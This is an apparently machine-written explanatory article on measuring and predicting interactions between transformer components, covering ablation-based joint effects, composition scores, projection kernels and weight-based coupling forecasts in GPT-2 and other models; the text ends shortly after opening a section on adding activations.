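# Predicting interactions between neural network components from weights and activations

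## What it means for two components to interact, and how it is measured

Two components of a neural network interact when the effect of removing one depends on whether the other is present, or when one uses the other's output. A component is any part that an experimenter can change while leaving the rest alone, from a whole layer down to a single neuron. Interactions matter most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts. A part-by-part explanation holds only if the parts' separate effects, together with a list of interactions short enough to write down, add up to what the whole network does.

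Measuring every interaction by experiment soon becomes impractical, because each pair of components needs its own run of the model over a set of inputs. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five language models that had between 234 and 1,188 components each when every attention head and every MLP block counted as one, and up to 350,208 when they counted single MLP neurons. A model with 1,188 components has about 705,000 pairs, and one with 350,208 has about 61 billion. Researchers are therefore interested in predicting interactions with less computation, from either the weights, which are the numbers set by training, or the activations, which are the numbers the network computes on a particular input.

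### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A final matrix then converts the last vector into logits, the raw scores for each token that might come next.

Most interpretability work follows the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. A layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding its own result. Because layers only add to the stream, a signal written early stays available to every later layer unless some component cancels it.

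Attention heads move information between token positions. A head has four weight matrices, but they matter only as two products. The query-key product $W_Q^\top W_K$ determines where the head looks: it scores every pair of positions, and a normalising function, the softmax, turns the scores into a pattern of attention $A$. The output-value product $W_O W_V$ determines what the head carries over from the positions it looks at. If $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, the head adds

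$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

to the stream at position $i$. The heads of one layer run in parallel and add their outputs separately, so no head can read another head of its own layer.

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, writes it as a sum of independent units. Each unit has a read row $w$ and a write column $c$, and adds $\phi(w \cdot z)\,c$ to the stream, where $z$ is the layer's input and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Without $\phi$, the layer would reduce to a single matrix. Transformers also apply layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer reads it, so how a layer reads each signal depends slightly on all the others.

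### Removing a component

An ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output. Researchers use three main replacements, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines. Zero ablation sets the output to zero at every position. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a dataset (in that paper, 20,000 samples, with a separate average for each token position). Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on another input. For that input, many researchers choose a prompt that differs from the original only in the detail the task depends on, and they usually call this activation patching.

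Let $Y(S)$ be the network's score on some task when the set of components $S$ is ablated, and $Y(\emptyset)$ its score when intact. The damage is

$$D(S) = Y(\emptyset) - Y(S).$$

The damage depends on what replaces a component's output, because the three ablations remove different things. Much of what a component writes may be the same on every input, and later layers were trained with that constant present. Zero ablation removes both the constant and the part that varies, while mean ablation keeps the constant. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) calls zero ablation the more aggressive of the two because zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later, relevant components inputs outside the range they received in training. In its experiments, models pruned by zero ablation had to keep more components to perform well.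 *Circuit Compositions* (2024) found that the two methods gave very similar results for one class of string-editing operations but not for another.

The choice of replacement value does not always matter. Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. But researchers can't assume this in advance. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six decisions that go into an ablation experiment, including the replacement value, the token positions affected and the size of the units ablated. It argues that published evaluations of circuits (small sets of components that together account for one behaviour) are sensitive to all six. A measurement of an interaction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the ablation was done.

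### Communication and joint effect

The word "interaction" covers two different quantities. One is communication, in which a component writes a signal into the residual stream and a later component reads it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example. Suppose a text contains the token A followed by B, and A later appears again. An early attention head, called the previous-token head, copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of B carries information about A. When A reappears, a later head, called the induction head, attends to positions that carry information about the current token, in this case the position of B, and raises the logit of B. The induction head's key matrix reads from the same subspace that the previous-token head writes to. Because the stream is linear, multiplying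 the writing matrix of one component by the reading matrix of the other gives a direct connection between the two, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight.

The other quantity is the joint effect, and ablations define it:

$$I(A,B) = D(AB) - D(A) - D(B).$$

$I$ is the damage from ablating both components minus the sum of the damages from ablating each alone. If two components independently contribute 0.5 each to a score of 1, ablating either one alone causes damage of 0.5 and ablating both causes damage of 1, so $I$ is zero.

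If A and B are redundant, so that either one is enough, ablating one alone does no damage, but ablating both does total damage. The damages from ablating A, B and both are 0, 0 and 1, so $I = +1$. If A and B are instead links in one chain, where B works only on A's output, ablating either one does total damage, and ablating the other as well adds none. The damages are 1, 1 and 1, so $I = -1$. The same values arise when A and B work in parallel and the network needs both, so a negative $I$ does not prove that one component feeds the other.

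Both cases are called "redundancy", so the literature is easy to misread. People who focus on the components use the word for the backup pair, because either part is dispensable while the other works. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris use it this way in a post on attribution written mostly at Redwood Research. In their example, changing one word of a long sentence makes no difference to a classifier that detects French, but changing all the words does. People who focus on the damages use the word for the chain, because the damages from the two ablations overlap. "Synergy" is ambiguous in the same way, with the two cases swapped. It is safer to call an interaction super-additive when the joint damage exceeds the sum of the single damages ($I > 0$) and sub-additive when it falls short ($I < 0$).

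Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) made an early measurement of this kind in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained a very small network, with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, to recognise handwritten digits, and it reached 94.64% accuracy. They then ablated units in the first hidden layer, singly and in pairs, by setting their incoming weights to zero, and looked for pairs for which ablating both units did more damage than the two single ablations added together. They called this redundancy, meaning that the units back each other up. The effect was strongest for units 4 and 16. The network classified more than half of the images of the digit 6 correctly with either unit 12 or unit 19 ablated alone, but misclassified those images with both ablated.

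The sign of $I$ can be confusing when an ablation improves accuracy. In one of their results, ablating units 5 and 10 together improved accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 percentage points, while ablating them separately improved it by 3.14 and 0.45. The joint improvement is larger than the sum, but an improvement counts as negative damage, so $I$ is about $-1.6$ points. Accuracy is also bounded. Once a network is reduced to guessing, further ablation can lower its accuracy very little, so two large damages will look sub-additive whatever the units do.

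Meyes and colleagues also found that units whose incoming weights had changed most during training tended to matter most when ablated, and they confirmed this pattern on 400 units from 20 further networks. They used weights to predict only the effects of ablating single units, and did not try to predict the effects of ablating pairs.

### How the two quantities are related

Two components can have a joint effect without communicating, and the reverse is also possible. Two heads in the same layer cannot communicate, but they can back each other up. A component may also read another's signal and use it for something that the chosen score does not measure, so the two communicate even though $I$ is zero.

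A stripped-down network with only linear maps makes the connection exact. The stream starts as a vector $x$. Component A adds $Ax$, component B reads the result and adds $B(x + Ax)$, and the score is the product of a fixed vector $w$ with the final stream. Work out the four scores under zero ablation, put them into the formula for $I$, and almost everything cancels:

$$I(A,B) = -\,w^\top B A\, x.$$

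The matrix $BA$ is the virtual weight from A to B, so a chain contributes to the joint effect. If the path through A and B raises the score, the interaction is sub-additive, as expected. But the virtual weight is only one of three factors. The vector $w$ determines whether B's output affects this score, and $x$ determines whether this input produces any signal along the path. Weights alone supply $BA$, and also $w$ if the score is simple, but not $x$.

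For mean ablation, the same algebra instead gives $-w^\top BA(x - \bar{x})$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average input. This averages to zero over the dataset, however large $BA$ is. Two experimenters studying the same pair in the same network could therefore report a strong interaction using zero ablation and none using mean ablation. In real transformers, attention patterns, the function $\phi$ and normalisation all add terms that no product of weight matrices contains.

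### A measured case

The Greater-Than task is an example from a real network, GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model from 2019. The prompt reads like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and a sensible continuation is a number above 32. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) scored the model by the average logit of the year endings above the starting year minus the average logit of the rest. They used 1,000 prompts, each paired with a version in which the starting year ends in 01, and ablated an MLP layer by replacing its output with its mean output over the 01 prompts.

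Ablating MLP1 alone (the count starts at zero) lowered the score by 0.374. Ablating MLP2 alone lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, and so

$$I = 1.107 - 0.374 - 0.517 = 0.216.$$

The pair is super-additive, and about a fifth of the joint damage is invisible to anyone who ablates the layers one at a time. Here are all six pairs among the first four MLP layers, under two kinds of ablation:

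| Pair | $I$, mean ablation | $I$, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MLP0 and MLP1 | −0.286 | −0.282 |
| MLP0 and MLP2 | −0.391 | −0.429 |
| MLP0 and MLP3 | −0.361 | −0.394 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 | +0.216 | +0.194 |
| MLP1 and MLP3 | −0.039 | −0.057 |
| MLP2 and MLP3 | +0.134 | +0.087 |

Hanna and colleagues, who first mapped this circuit in 2023, described the early MLPs as a chain in which each relies on those before it, except that MLP2 does not rely on MLP1. A pure chain would give negative values throughout. MLP0 behaves like the first link in such a chain, but MLP2 does not fit the pattern. Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that MLP2 partly compensates for MLP1 and MLP3.

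The signs stay the same when the type of ablation changes, although the two smallest values shift by a third or more. The interpretation that the components compensate for each other is less certain than the measurements. Hanna and colleagues had not ablated any combinations, so there was no independent result to check it against, and normalisation can produce a positive value even when two components have no special relation. Olsson and colleagues had warned about this in 2022. When two heads do similar work and a later step rescales the total, removing one head understates its contribution.

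### Larger sets

The same 2026 paper has a theorem about what happens when several components go at once. In the notation used here, for any set $C$,

$$D(C) = \sum_{i \in C} D(i) \;+ \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} I(T).$$

The damage from patching several components together is the sum of the damages from patching each one alone, plus one interaction term for every pair, triple and larger subset. This identity holds for any function. It does not limit the size of the summed interaction terms, so scores from patching components one at a time may not predict the effect of patching them together. MacLeod and colleagues point out that anyone who leaves interactions unmeasured is assuming that they are zero.

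The general term is known as the Möbius expansion:

$$I(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|} D(R).$$

For two components, this measure reduces to the formula above. For three, it takes the damage for all three together, subtracts the damage for each pair and adds back the damage for each component alone. If three components all back one another up, the single and pair damages are 0, so every pairwise interaction is zero and the triple term is $+1$. A chain of three links also has a triple term of $+1$, so the sign that distinguishes a backup from a chain for two components no longer does so for three.

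A second task in GPT-2 small, indirect object identification, shows how large the neglected terms can get. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary", and the score is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues had traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues resampled those 26 heads, the score fell by 4.75. Resampling the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. If the two effects were additive, resampling all 144 would lower the score by about 6.2, but it fell by only 3.68, less than for the circuit alone. The interaction between the two groups is therefore about −2.5. The heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit has been resampled.

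The paper also measures how a single component interacts with everything that bypasses it. This quantity, INT, has the opposite sign to $I$, so a negative INT goes with backup. Restoring head 9 in layer 9 during a run on the altered prompt raises the score by 2.575, but removing it from a run on the original prompt lowers the score by only 0.294. Both numbers are standard measures of the head's importance, and they differ by a factor of nearly nine because the rest of the network is in a different state in the two runs.

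This term equals the change in the component's output, times the change in what bypasses it, times the average curvature of the later computation between the two states. It is therefore small when the replacement input is close to the original, and zero when the later computation is linear over that range. The measurements are consistent with this. On a subject-verb agreement task, where the paired prompts differ in one word, restoring heads and removing them ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.996). On indirect object identification with all the names replaced, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. The authors also tested 129 small transformers that a compiler had built from programs, with each variable in its own part of the stream. In 99 of them the term was effectively zero. Because such models contain so few interactions,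 good results on them are weak evidence that a method can forecast interactions.

A modern model has hundreds of thousands of pairs of components and far more triples, so nobody will measure every interaction term. Researchers disagree about what could replace measurement and still pass validation on held-out cases, meaning cases not used to build the forecast. One view is that the trained weights are enough, because they fix every route by which one component can affect another. A second is that weights give only the possible routes, and that activations recorded on data are also needed to learn which routes carry any signal. A third is that only direct intervention reveals some interactions, because they appear only when something breaks, as in self-repair, where other components take over the work of an ablated one.

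## The case for reading interactions from the weights

The result of an ablation holds only for the prompts, score and replacement value that the experimenter chose. The trained weights are the same for every prompt, and they contain every route by which one component can affect another.

The weights alone are enough to establish some limits on interactions with certainty. A later component reads the residual stream through a fixed matrix, so it responds only to signals along the directions that matrix picks up. If an earlier component writes entirely outside those directions, the product of the two components' matrices is zero, and no prompt can make the later component react directly to the earlier one, apart from small effects of normalisation. A small product limits the direct effect of a signal of a given size. Recorded runs cannot establish these limits, because an untested prompt might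 exceed them.

Reading interactions from the weights can also cover more of the network than circuit studies do. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that circuit studies usually start from a behaviour, isolate the part of the network that produces it, and then examine the matrices in that part. This works when researchers know the behaviour in advance, but it doesn't explain components outside the named circuits.

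Products of trained matrices are almost never exactly zero, and some are sizeable only because features share limited dimensions, even though they serve no useful function. Predicting interactions from these products therefore requires choosing how large a product must be before it indicates an interaction, and testing that threshold experimentally.

### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues proposed the standard measure, the composition score, in December 2021. It follows from working out where an earlier head's output enters a later head's computation. Call the earlier head A and the later head B. Let $W$ be A's output-value product, so that A adds $Wa_i$ to the stream at position $i$, where $a_i$ is the weighted average of what A read. Write $r_i$ for the rest of the stream at that position, and $M$ for B's query-key product. Before the softmax, and up to a constant, B's score for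 looking from position $i$ to position $j$ is $(r_i + Wa_i)^\top M (r_j + Wa_j)$. Multiplying out gives

$$r_i^\top M r_j \;+\; r_i^\top (MW)\, a_j \;+\; a_i^\top (W^\top M)\, r_j \;+\; a_i^\top (W^\top M W)\, a_j.$$

The term with $MW$ is A's effect on B's keys, which represent what is at each position B could attend to. The term with $W^\top M$ is A's effect on B's queries, which represent what B looks for. The term with $W^\top M W$ is A's effect on both at once. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) proves that the normalised size of $W^\top M W$ never exceeds that of $MW$ or $W^\top M$, so a separate score for it is unnecessary. (This is not the Wang whose group traced the indirect-object circuit.) A can also affect B's values, which are what B carries over. That connection is $NW$, where $N$ is B's output-value product.

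All three connections have the same form, and so one formula covers them:

$$C = \frac{\|XW\|_F}{\|X\|_F\,\|W\|_F}.$$

Here $X$ is $M^\top$ for queries, $M$ for keys and $N$ for values. The Frobenius norm, $\|\cdot\|_F$, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $C$ lies between 0 and 1.

Take a stream with only two dimensions. Suppose A writes three times as strongly along the first dimension as along the second, and B reads twice as strongly along the first:

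$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad XW = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The three norms are $\sqrt{10}$, $\sqrt{5}$ and $\sqrt{37}$, so $C = \sqrt{37}/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.86$. If B instead reads twice as strongly along the second dimension as along the first, the diagonal of $XW$ becomes 3 and 2, and $C$ falls to $\sqrt{13}/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.51$.

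The baseline for these numbers comes from Wang, who proves that if you rotate either matrix at random, the average of $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the stream. In two dimensions, that corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.71, so the original pair is above chance and the altered pair is below it. In GPT-2 small, whose stream has width 768, chance is about 0.036.

Wang also expresses $C^2$ in terms of the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into a sum of pieces. Each piece reads along one direction and writes along one direction, with a strength called its singular value. $C^2$ is the average squared cosine between the directions A writes and the directions B reads. Each direction is weighted by its squared strength, so a few strong directions can dominate the average. In the example, B's two directions have 80% and 20% of its squared strength and A's have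 90% and 10%, so $C^2 = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$.

The score $C$ covers only one of the three factors in the joint effect of the linear network described earlier, the matrix product. $C$ has no sign, and it removes the product's overall size, so making A's output ten times stronger leaves $C$ unchanged.

In small models, the score still identifies the right heads. Elhage and colleagues found large key scores between previous-token heads and induction heads in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked the same scores as a small model trained. In the later stages, the scores between the future induction heads and first-layer heads other than the previous-token heads dropped.

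### Splitting a head into single directions

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested the score on GPT-2 small in *Talking Heads*. They used the indirect-object circuit because earlier interventions had shown which of its heads interact. In the sentence about Mary and John, a duplicate-token head detects that "John" has occurred before. Inhibition heads read this information and send a signal to the mover heads, which copy a name to the output. The signal makes the mover heads attend less to "John", so they copy "Mary". Duplicate-token head 3.0 (head 0 of layer 3) feeds the values of inhibition head 7.9, which feeds the queries of mover head 9.9.

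The raw composition scores were mostly noise. Heads that were known to interact did not reliably score higher than random heads.

Merullo and colleagues suspected that heads communicate along only one or two directions. Each head in GPT-2 small passes everything through a 64-dimensional bottleneck, so its output-value product has 64 pieces under the SVD, and a score that averages over all of them could bury a signal carried by one. They therefore went piece by piece:

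1. Decompose a head's output-value product into its 64 components.
2. Compute the composition score between each component and a later head, in place of the whole matrix.
3. Look for a component whose score stands far above the rest.
4. Hold that component fixed and score every other head against it, both the earlier heads that could write to it and the later heads that could read from it.

Component 2 of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average component when paired with mover head 9.9. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant component each, and duplicate-token head 3.0 had two. For the last step, Merullo and colleagues started from component 6 of head 7.9, and the heads of the known circuit now stood out from the rest. They report recovering almost the whole circuit without running the model on any text.

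They then checked that the components matter to the model's behaviour, measuring the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the highest-scoring component from a single inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7 to 14%, although it had little effect for head 7.3. Keeping only the best component of each inhibition head preserved close to half of the difference (0.3 out of 0.7), while keeping only the component with the largest singular value preserved just 0.04. These heads therefore write more strongly to other directions than to the channel, which explains why an average weighted by strength misses it.

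This is good evidence that the channels exist in the weights, but weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast them. The starting component came from a head whose role and partners were already known, and Merullo and colleagues judged the recovery by eye from a plot, without an error rate. The method also failed on one of the best-established links in the model, from previous-token head 4.11 to the keys of induction head 5.5, where no component stood out.

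Merullo and colleagues made one attempt at a real forecast. They searched for components that compose strongly with mover head 9.9 and found four heads that nobody had linked to copying before (6.1, 6.2, 6.7 and 8.3). They followed up 8.3, which had the strongest score. Deleting its component changed the inhibition measure by less than 0.01. Adding its output direction to the stream raised 9.9's attention to the expected word slightly on average, but the results varied between examples. The researchers think that 8.3 signals which earlier words are relevant, and they leave a proper test to others.

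### Comparing whole subspaces

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, also blame the weighting by strength, but their remedy is to ignore strength altogether. Head A's output matrix $W_O$ can write anywhere in a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream, and head B's query matrix reads from another 64-dimensional subspace. The projection kernel measures how much the two overlap. Find the direction in each subspace that makes the smallest angle with the other, and call that angle $\theta_1$. Then find the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to those already used, and continue until all 64 are done. The kernel is

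$$PK = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i,$$

which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 64 for identical ones. The same calculation works for B's keys and values. In the two-dimensional example above, both matrices cover the whole stream, so the kernel takes its maximum value of 2 whichever dimension B reads more strongly.

As a baseline, Yamagiwa and colleagues derive the approximate distribution of the kernel for two random subspaces. Its mean is $64^2/768 \approx 5.33$, and their formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.11. They warn against using this distribution for significance tests. Even the kind of weight pairing that came closest to it had a noticeably different spread, so a kernel value that differs from the baseline does not by itself show a connection.

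The two measures mostly agree across all pairs of heads, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations are −0.25 for queries, −0.11 for keys and 0.19 for values. The measures therefore agree about which pairs are weakly connected, but not about which are strongly connected, which is mainly what a forecast needs to predict.

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the measures by ranking all 9,504 pairs in GPT-2 small and checking how well the top of the ranking picked out the 36 of 144 heads with known roles. The figures below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking would score roughly 0.25.

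| Connection into | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| Keys | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| Values | 0.289 | 0.215 |

On this test, the composition score beats chance only for keys and falls slightly below it for queries and values. The kernel is clearly better, and on average it also beats the composition score in two other small models, BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B (0.251 against 0.190). But for values in GPT-2 small, two general-purpose measures of matrix similarity do better than both. The test is also lenient. It gives a pair credit for containing heads with known roles, whether or not they are known to interact, so a measure that merely favoured the right layers would score above chance.

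The kernel misses some known connections. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads feed the keys of the inhibition heads, but these links are not among the kernel's 30 strongest key connections. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), which ranks connections using prompts, finds both. Among the inputs to an inhibition head's keys, duplicate-token heads had a median rank of 4 and appeared in 91% of the paper's analyses, and induction heads had a median rank of 5 and appeared in 93%. The kernel may miss these links because it counts all 64 directions equally. If a signal uses only one direction, as Merullo and colleagues found for inhibition, it can add at most 1 to a total that is already about 5.3 by chance.

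Many newer models encode position by rotating the queries and keys, so they have no single fixed query-key product, and Merullo and colleagues could not calculate query and key scores for them. The kernel avoids this problem because it compares $W_O$ with the query or key matrix separately, and the rotation happens only after the head has read from the stream. But many newer models also share key and value matrices between heads, so the kernel produces ties between those heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested no model above a billion parameters and left out the MLP layers.

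### Mapping every connection at once

Wang's map includes MLP neurons as well as attention heads and the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Wang computes the composition score, which he or she calls the coupling coefficient, for every pair in which one component writes to the stream and a later one reads from it. For two neurons, the coefficient is the absolute cosine between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. GPT-2 small has about 630 million candidate pairs, and scoring them all takes 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Pythia-6.9B has 130 billion, far more than any ablation study could test, and scoring them takes 11 minutes.

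In a randomly initialised network, almost every pair of heads scores near chance. Training changes nearly all of them. In GPT-2 small, 55% of the key connections between heads score at least two standard deviations above chance, and 34% score at least two below. Wang calls the low-scoring pairs avoidant, because the later head reads from directions that the earlier head hardly uses. Neurons have strong links too. GPT-2 small has 140,927 pairs of neurons with a cosine of 0.2 or more, compared with about 14 expected by chance. Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 also tend to be active together on ordinary text. Their median absolute correlation is 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs, so at least some of the connections in the weights carry signals.

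If about half of all head connections score above chance, an above-chance score is not enough to identify an interaction. Wang therefore compares each connection with others that enter the later head in the same way and span the same number of layers. A connection counts only if its score is exceptional within that group. Wang sets the threshold so that at most 5% of the selected connections should be false discoveries. Of the 28,512 possible head-to-head connections in GPT-2 small, 1,051 pass.

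For each of the model's five induction heads, previous-token head 4.11 has the highest key score of any head writing into it. The single-component method failed on this link. The two results are compatible if the signal is spread over many directions, because the connection would then appear in the whole matrix but not in any single component. Wang's comparison is also easier because it ranks the possible writers for a reader already known to be an induction head.

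A standard clustering algorithm then divided the selected connections into five communities of heads. One community, with 30 heads, contained all five induction heads and two of the three name movers, and did so in all ten runs of the algorithm. Wang tested this community by giving the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Random tokens are unpredictable the first time, so the fall in the model's loss from the first block to the second measures copying from context. Wang then ablated heads by fixing the value each one carries at its average over a text corpus. Ablating the whole community removed 94.7% of the copying, while ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%.

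This result is weaker evidence for reading interactions from the weights than it first appears, because ablating the five induction heads alone destroys 60.8% of the copying, and researchers had already identified those heads from their behaviour. The fairest way to test whether the other 25 heads do more than random ones would be a control that ablates the five induction heads along with 25 random heads from the same layers. Wang describes the other 25 as nearly inert when ablated one at a time. If that is right, the community contains super-additive interactions, which single ablations would miss and a forecast should find. But the test ablated the whole set at once, so it does not show which pairs interact.

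The scores, the selection of connections and the communities all come from the weights alone, but the labels on the heads and the choice of which community to ablate come from behaviour. Wang ablated this community because its function was already known. The functions of the other four are still unknown.

The same division applies to Wang's second experiment, which pooled the coefficients of all the heads to find two directions in the stream that induction depends on. For GPT-2, the calculation uses only weights. The Pythia models have no matrix of positions, so Wang estimated one from activations on 32 random sequences. Deleting the two directions removed 82 to 96% of the copying in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. Deleting the first two also raised the loss on ordinary text, by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the Pythia models.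 A model guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8 nats, so the Pythia models could barely predict text at all, and their drop in copying is poor evidence that the two directions are specific to induction.

Wang is explicit that the map shows potential connections. Whether a coupled pair exchanges anything on a given input is a question for activations.

### Testing the weights against measured couplings

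In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) compare a score from the weights with the measured size of an interaction, component by component. None of the studies above makes this comparison. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. They scored each answer as the average logit of the correct verdict words minus that of the incorrect ones. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for between 53 and 57% of the total effect.

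They then studied 81 later directions, mostly single MLP neurons, which they had selected from the weights because their output raises or lowers words related to truth and falsity. For each of them, they changed the core's activation by a controlled amount, the dose $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the core has its normal value, at $\lambda = -1$ it has its value on the partner statement, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between. At each dose they measured $E_r(\lambda)$, the drop in the score when they replaced direction $r$'s activation with its value on the partner statement. Over this range the results lie close to a straight line:

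$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ is the coupling between the core and $r$. If ablating the core means moving it to the midpoint, then the joint-effect interaction is $I \approx E_r(0) - E_r(1) = -\gamma_r$. The match is approximate because the replacement value for $r$ also changes with the dose. A negative slope (which Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight) therefore corresponds to a super-additive pair, and a positive slope (a relay) to a sub-additive one. Of the 81 directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative and 16 positive. The fitted lines also predicted the results at two doses left out of the fit, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Those doses lie between the fitted ones, and a slightly curved line predicts them better, so this is stronger evidence that the response is smooth than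 that it is strictly linear.

Ahmad and colleagues explain self-repair by a counterweight that opposes the core all the time, even in the intact model. Ablating the core removes the signal that the counterweight was opposing, so the opposition disappears and the counterweight appears to compensate for the loss. If this is right, it greatly strengthens the case for forecasting from weights, because interactions that seem to appear only after an ablation were already there. The paper does not rule out components that have almost no coupling in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

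The forecast itself is what they call wiring alignment. Let $w_c$ be the direction that a core neuron $c$ writes to, and let $v$ be any of the rows through which $r$ reads the stream. Then

$$a_r = \max_{c,\,v} \frac{|\langle v, w_c\rangle|}{\|v\|\,\|w_c\|}, \qquad z_r = \frac{a_r - \hat\mu_r}{\hat\sigma_r}.$$

So $a_r$ is the largest absolute cosine between what the core writes and what $r$ reads, and $z_r$ compares it with the mean and standard deviation of the same quantity for 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Nobody fitted $z_r$ to the measured couplings. The table gives its rank correlation (Spearman's $\rho$) with $|\gamma_r|$ in each model:

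| Model | Directions | $\rho$ with coupling size | Permutation $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 0.555 | 0.006 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 0.823 | 0.00005 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 0.815 | 0.00025 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 0.729 | 0.00025 |

This is the best evidence so far that weights can predict a causal interaction. The result holds in four models that different companies trained separately, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the statistic only roughly ranks the directions from weakly to strongly coupled. It doesn't estimate the size of any coupling, and because it takes absolute values, it can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. That is a serious limitation when predicting the effect of a joint ablation. The statistic also covers only the direct path from the core to $r$, so it misses any coupling that works by changing attention patterns.

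Another concern is that the statistic may be picking out directions that matter to the verdict in general, whether or not they interact with the core. Its rank correlation with $|E_r(1)|$, the size of $r$'s effect in the intact model, is 0.68 to 0.86, about as strong as its correlation with the coupling. This effect and the coupling are hard to separate because $E_r(1) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r$ includes the coupling. When Ahmad and colleagues estimated the slopes from only the doses 0 and −1, leaving out the intact model, the correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.83. They do not claim that the weights encode the coupling separately from the effect in the intact model.

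Sixteen other directions, each in the same layer as a core neuron or an earlier one, served as a control. They cannot read what the core writes, however well aligned they are. Thirteen of the sixteen had less coupling than their alignment would predict. One neuron in Qwen had an alignment of 14 standard deviations but only about 1/68 of the predicted coupling. Another neuron in the same layer had about four times the predicted coupling. It contributes strongly to the verdict alongside the core, so this looks like a joint effect between components that do not communicate, which the alignment between writer and reader cannot predict.

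The last test again uses the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and the ten circuit heads in the next two layers as the readers. Ahmad and colleagues used the ordinary composition score. For queries, it had a rank correlation of 0.818 with the size of the measured coupling ($p = 0.0056$, or 0.017 after correcting for testing three kinds of connection). For keys and values, the correlations were about −0.25. The mechanism suggests that the link should be through queries, because the later heads use the name movers' output to determine where to attend. Ranking ten heads that all belong to a known circuit is much easier than distinguishing known partners from random heads, the task for which Merullo and colleagues used the raw score and got mostly noise. Ahmad and colleagues describe their result as a correspondence well above chance rather than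 a predictor.

In both experiments, researchers had already found the core by running the model. In the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues first noticed the core neurons because their activations separated true statements from false ones, then confirmed them by intervention. A scan of the weights also picked out these neurons, but only as candidates among others related to truth words. The weights can therefore help a researcher who knows where to start decide which couplings to measure first. Nobody has yet used them to find the starting point and forecast its interactions without running the model.

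## The case for adding activations to the weights

In the linear network described earlier, a virtual weight had no effect when the input sent no signal along it. In a real network, the later component must also respond. If it stays off, as a neuron does when its total input is below a threshold, the signal usually goes no further. On this view, a connection matters only if both components are active on the same real input, and finding out how often that happens requires running the model.

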